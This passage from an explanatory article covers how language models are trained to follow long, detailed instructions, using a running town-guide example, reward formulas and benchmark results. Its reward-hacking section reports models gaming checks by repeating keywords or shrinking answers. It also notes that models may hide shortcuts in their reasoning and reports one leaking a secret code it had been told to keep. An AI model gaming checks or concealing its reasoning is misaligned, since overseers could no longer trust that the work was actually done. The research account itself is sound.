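Steering has to act on the hidden state every time a model writes, whereas training changes the model's parameters once. The trained model then needs no extra software to write the town guide. A publisher can train an open-weight model, but for a closed one it relies mostly on what the provider has done. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on example outputs that follow their instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

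### Learning from long examples

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in an example answer by minimising

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_{<t})$$

The last token of each example is the end-of-sequence token, so the model also learns when to stop. Bai and colleagues showed in 2024 that the length of the answers in the training data limits how much a model writes. They asked eight models for texts of up to 30,000 words, and none wrote much more than 2,000. They then fine-tuned GLM-4-9B three times on a collection of 180,000 chat examples, removing answers longer than 500 words for the first run, 1,000 for the second and 2,000 for the third. The three models wrote at most about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The second and third training sets differed in only about 2% of their examples, so the amount of data cannot explain why the maximum output doubled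 between those runs.

Bai and colleagues raised the 2,000-word ceiling by adding long examples to the training data. They used AgentWrite, their system for writing from a plan, to produce 6,000 answers of 2,000 to 32,000 words. Models trained on these together with the ordinary examples could write more than 10,000 words in one answer. The ceiling was found in models from 2024, but the experiment suggests that if a model stops at section 20 of the guide with plenty of its permitted output unused, the cause may be a lack of long training examples.

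The publisher could make its own examples by having a model write guides section by section, repairing them, and keeping only those that pass all 112 checks. One weakness of training on these examples is that the loss weights every token equally. The bus route number in section 35 is one token among more than 10,000, so an error there adds little to the loss.

### A reward for the town guide

Reinforcement learning can score the checks directly. Most of the work described here uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which repeats four steps:

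1. The model writes several guides from the same prompt.
2. A program gives each guide $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in guides with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, and lowers it in guides with a negative one.

A reward that gives credit for each check passed could be

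$$R = \frac{J}{4}\left(\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} L_k + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50} Y_k + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=5,10,\dots,50} B_k + F\right)$$

Each symbol is 1 if its check passes and 0 if it fails. $J$ stands for valid JSON, $L_k$ for the length of section $k$, $Y_k$ for the absence of "you", $B_k$ for the bus route and $F$ for a consistent founding date. $J$ multiplies everything else because a program cannot find the sections in a broken file. Averaging within each constraint gives the ten bus-route checks as much weight as the 50 length checks, so a guide that names no routes scores 0.75 even though it passes 91% of its checks.

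An all-or-nothing reward multiplies the same results:

$$R_{\text{all}} = J \cdot F \cdot \prod_{k=1}^{50} L_k Y_k \cdot \prod_{k=5,10,\dots,50} B_k$$

With one missing route, $R$ is 0.975 and $R_{\text{all}}$ is 0. $R_{\text{all}}$ suits a publisher whose software rejects any fault, but it often gives the model nothing to learn from. If each section complies with probability 0.9, only about 0.5% of guides are flawless. In 96% of groups of eight, every guide scores zero, so every advantage is zero.

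Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reinforce. *VerIF* (2025) reports that two fine-tuned models could produce compliant answers to IFEval prompts when given enough attempts, so training could make those answers more common. But IFEval answers are short, and a model may not produce a flawless 50-section guide in any practical number of attempts.

The Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory combines the two kinds of reward in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), to train a model that uses tools. Successful attempts receive the all-or-nothing advantage. Failed attempts also receive half of a second advantage, which ranks them against one another by the share of criteria they met:

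$$A_i = A_i^{\text{all}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{all},i} = 0]\,A_i^{\text{share}}$$

The table applies the three methods to four invented guides. To keep the arithmetic simple, the partial reward is the share of sections that pass all their checks.

| Guide | Faultless sections | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, share of sections | Advantage, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 1.73 | 0.81 | 1.73 |
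| B | 49 | −0.58 | 0.69 | −0.11 |
| C | 45 | −0.58 | 0.19 | −0.35 |
| D | 30 | −0.58 | −1.68 | −1.27 |

The all-or-nothing reward penalises guide B as much as guide D. Rewarding the share of sections gives B almost as much as A, although the publisher would have to reject B. The combined method gives A a clearly higher reward and still distinguishes a near miss from a poor guide.

All three methods give each guide a single score, so a penalty for guide B also lowers the probability of its 49 good sections. A program could avoid this by having the model write section 35 eight times after the same 34 sections and applying each score only to that section's tokens. This penalizes the right tokens if the error is in section 35. It works less well if the error began earlier, for instance if the model numbered two sections 21, and it cannot reward the model for keeping a founding date consistent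 across the guide unless the program compares sections.

A rubric extends the method to requirements that a program cannot check. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model writes a rubric, or list of criteria, for each instruction, a trained verifier judges the answers against it, and reinforcement learning uses the verdicts. Rewarding the whole rubric added 6.7 percentage points on the paper's own benchmark, which has expert-written criteria. Goldstein and colleagues note that the rubric generator, the verifier and the training code are not public, so other researchers cannot easily repeat the result.

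### Training for length

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to write long texts without giving it example answers for the reinforcement learning. A second model estimated a suitable range of lengths for each request, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. For a text of $\ell$ words, the length reward was

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \leq \ell \leq L_{\text{upper}} \\[1ex] \dfrac{\ell}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } \ell < L_{\text{lower}} \\[2ex] \dfrac{L_{\max} - \ell}{L_{\max} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } \ell > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

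A model can reach a length target by repeating its paragraphs, so a second reward penalised repetition and incorrect formatting. A third reward came from a model trained on human preferences between texts. The researchers converted each reward into an advantage before averaging the three, so that the reward with the largest values would not dominate.

The length and writing scores rose steadily during training. Wu and colleagues also report a large rise in the model's rating against six other models, but this is weaker evidence of better writing than it seems. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, and the preference model used in training was built on the same network, so the two may favor similar writing. The rewards also did not measure whether the model followed detailed instructions, such as naming a bus route.

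Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, start from the idea that a model cannot keep to a length it has no sense of. They reward each answer according to its distance from the target $c$:

$$R_{\text{len}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|\ell - c|}{c}\right)$$

They then show the model its own answers, ask how many words each contains, and train it on the correct count. This second task has a small weight that falls to zero by the end of training. The table gives scores on LIFEBench, the test of exact and maximum lengths:

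| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on examples | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 30.1 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 29.0 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 42.6 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Fine-tuning on examples made all four models worse on this test. A likely reason is that examples show only successes, so the model never learns that 223 words is too many. Models trained only to count followed length instructions about as well as before, but they gained more from the length reward afterwards.

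In the paper's results, Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths problems fell 8 points, from 82.5 to 74.5, although the paper states that the largest loss on tests of knowledge and reasoning was 2.02 points.

Even the best result would not be accurate enough for the guide. Qwen2.5-7B missed its targets by 10.8% on average after LARFT. If its errors were normally distributed around a target of 175 words, about 71% of sections would fall between 150 and 200. A word-counting program would still be needed to find the rest. The evaluation also tested only lengths below 4,000 words, about half the guide's length.

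### Familiar and unfamiliar instructions

A model trained on one set of rules may learn to follow only those rules. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested this with IFBench, a benchmark of 58 constraints that do not appear in IFEval, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types. They deliberately chose challenging constraints for IFBench, however, so the added difficulty may explain part of the gap.

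Their training experiments are more direct evidence. They wrote 29 further constraints for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with those from IFEval. Reinforcement learning on the combined set raised an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, so some of the skill carried over to constraints the model had not practised. Better models can also satisfy more of the newer constraints. The Agents-A1 team raised a 35-billion-parameter model from 70.2% to 82.0% on IFBench by training it first with rewards from checking programs and then on long documents.

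Training on more varied constraints helped. Models trained on up to five or six constraints per prompt did better than models trained on fewer, although the test prompts contained at most three. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. For the guide, this suggests training with sections of 50 to 500 words and bus routes due at various intervals, not only with sections of 150 to 200 words and bus routes due every fifth section.

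Goldstein and colleagues compared IFTrain with their own LIFT-Train, whose rewards also cover what each section must discuss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each and tested it on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
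| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each kind of training helped most on the benchmark that resembled it. LIFT-Train avoided the small losses on the two outside benchmarks, but its gains there were under one point, so neither method taught a general ability to follow instructions. The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may overstate the improvement, because the same judge model supplied both the content rewards and the test scores, and it misses more than half of the violations people find. Training could have taught the model to make errors the judge misses.

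Training carried over better between constraints of different scope. When Qwen3-32B was trained only on constraints for named sections, its score on constraints that covered a whole document rose from 60.4 to 80.5. Training on both kinds raised it to 89.6. A publisher that trains a model for the guide should therefore include both section rules and whole-document rules. It made no difference whether the training examples ran from easy to hard or were mixed.

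### Passing the checks without doing the task

The reward $R$ for the guide has a serious gap because it does not require the sections to describe the town. A section of 170 random words that includes "route 12" would earn the maximum reward. Models learn to exploit such gaps during training, which researchers call reward hacking.

Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example. A prompt asked what price would earn a flower shop the most, and required an answer of at least 972 words that included certain keywords and highlighted six passages. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. When Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the median length of its answers to other prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. Some answers contained only the required words.

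To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a preference model that scores the general quality of an answer. If an answer earned any reward from the checks, it gained 1 for good quality or lost 0.5 for poor quality. Training with the checks alone had lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 33.5 to 21.3. With both rewards, the model scored 31.6. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 with the checks alone, so it lost most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints.

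Goldstein and colleagues put the content requirements into the reward. Their model's answers did not shrink in this way, even in a version that used whole-document prompts like those of IFTrain. For the guide, the publisher could add a reward term for whether each section covers the subject the plan assigns to it. A judge model would have to score that term, so its errors would affect the training.

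A subtler shortcut is to copy the instruction's wording into the text. Developers often create training instructions by having a model extract constraints from an existing article. These constraints can be so specific that a model satisfies them by pasting them into its answer. In *UNSPECIFIC*, Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) suspect that training on such constraints encourages copying. They did not test this by training a model, but they measured how superficially existing models satisfy constraints.

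Each model wrote articles of about 500 words under 39 constraints. GPT-4.1 mini then summarised each article to a quarter of its length, and two judge models checked which constraints the summary still met. With specific constraints on news articles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 89.6% in the article and 15.9% in the summary, while GPT-5 mini met 79.0% in the article and 30.6% in the summary. Sharma and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that the model satisfied constraints in passing, without making them part of the article's main story.

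But length explains much of the drop. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 mini wrote short news articles directly and met only 37.1% of the constraints, not far above the 29.3% that its summaries met. A summary would also omit many legitimate requirements. For example, the publisher wants route 12 mentioned once in section 35, but a good summary of the guide would leave it out. A better test for the guide is whether the sentence is useful to a visitor, as "Route 12 stops outside the museum" is and "This section names route 12" is not.

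### Instructions about the reasoning

Reasoning before the answer appears to help with long texts. In the LongWriter-Zero experiments, a model trained to plan before writing had scores close to zero at first, because it had to learn the format, but it later overtook a model that answered directly. Its final rating was about 1,200, compared with 700 for the other model. Planning may help the model divide the required length among the parts of a text.

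Users may also want to control the reasoning itself, for example to keep it short or to have it in a language they can read. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open-weight models 300 maths and science questions, each with one of six rules:

- Reason only in a given language.
- Stay below a word limit.
- End with an exact disclaimer.
- Use JSON.
- Write only in capital letters.
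- Use no commas.

On average, the models followed the rule in 15.6% of cases when it applied to their reasoning and in 57.3% when it applied to an explanation in the answer. Qwen3-235B had the highest answer score, at 78.7%, but reached only 25.0% in its reasoning. No model reasoned in JSON or in capitals, while DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language. The models followed the rules less often on harder sets of questions, even after Kwon and colleagues accounted for the length of the reasoning.

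One likely reason models break instructions in their reasoning is that training usually rewards the final answer and not the form of the reasoning. Telling the models they had broken the rule and letting them try again raised compliance by 16.6 percentage points on average, but no model reached 45%. Some of that gain came from shorter reasoning on the second attempt, which made the word limit easier to meet.

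Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on its own reasoning, which programs and another model had rewritten to follow the rules. With 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27% and accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%. The training examples came from different kinds of questions than the test, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy, but the training isn't worthwhile if the user only needs the answer.

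Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries another risk, because the model may stop mentioning a shortcut and still take it.

The guide's publisher rarely needs the model's reasoning to follow the style rules. It is safer to ask for the list of bus routes in the answer, where models follow instructions more often and a program can check the list.

### Where a decision goes wrong

Reasoning can still help to locate a failure. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied conversations in which a user's last message conflicts with an earlier system prompt that should take priority. They divide failures into three kinds, which would look like this in section 35 if the publisher had ranked the bus-route rule above a later request for shorter text:

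| Failure | What the reasoning contains | What the section contains |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the instruction | No mention of the bus-route rule | No route |
| Resolving the conflict | The rule, and a decision to leave the route out to save space | No route |
| Carrying out the decision | The rule, and a decision to name route 12 | No route |

Researchers placed zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between two conflicting instructions and tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures generally became more common as the distance grew, and their causes changed. Qwen mostly resolved formatting conflicts wrongly when no exchanges separated the instructions, but as exchanges were added, it increasingly failed to mention the system prompt's rule at all. Claude's failures in conflicts over protected information came mainly from the last stage, in which a model has to follow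 its own reasoning when it writes the answer. In one example, a model noted that its answer must not contain a secret code, then wrote pseudocode of its instructions that included the code.

A language model assigned the causes by reading the written reasoning, which is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer. The conflicts were also deliberate, while the guide's original rules are compatible, so failures to follow the original rules may have a different mix of causes.

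The distinction still suggests how to train the model. A model that overlooks distant rules needs training prompts with a lot of text between the rule and the place where it applies. One that gives priority to the wrong request needs examples in which conflicting requests are resolved correctly. If the model's reasoning is correct but the answer doesn't match, the reward has to come from checks on the finished text.

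Kariyappa and Suh had each model review its own draft and rewrite it if it broke a higher-priority rule, rather than training models on these lessons. The review removed 81% to 99% of the failures on formatting rules across three models. It also raised the median response time by 48%, even for requests without a conflict. A publisher producing one guide can accept that delay more easily than the cost of training a model.
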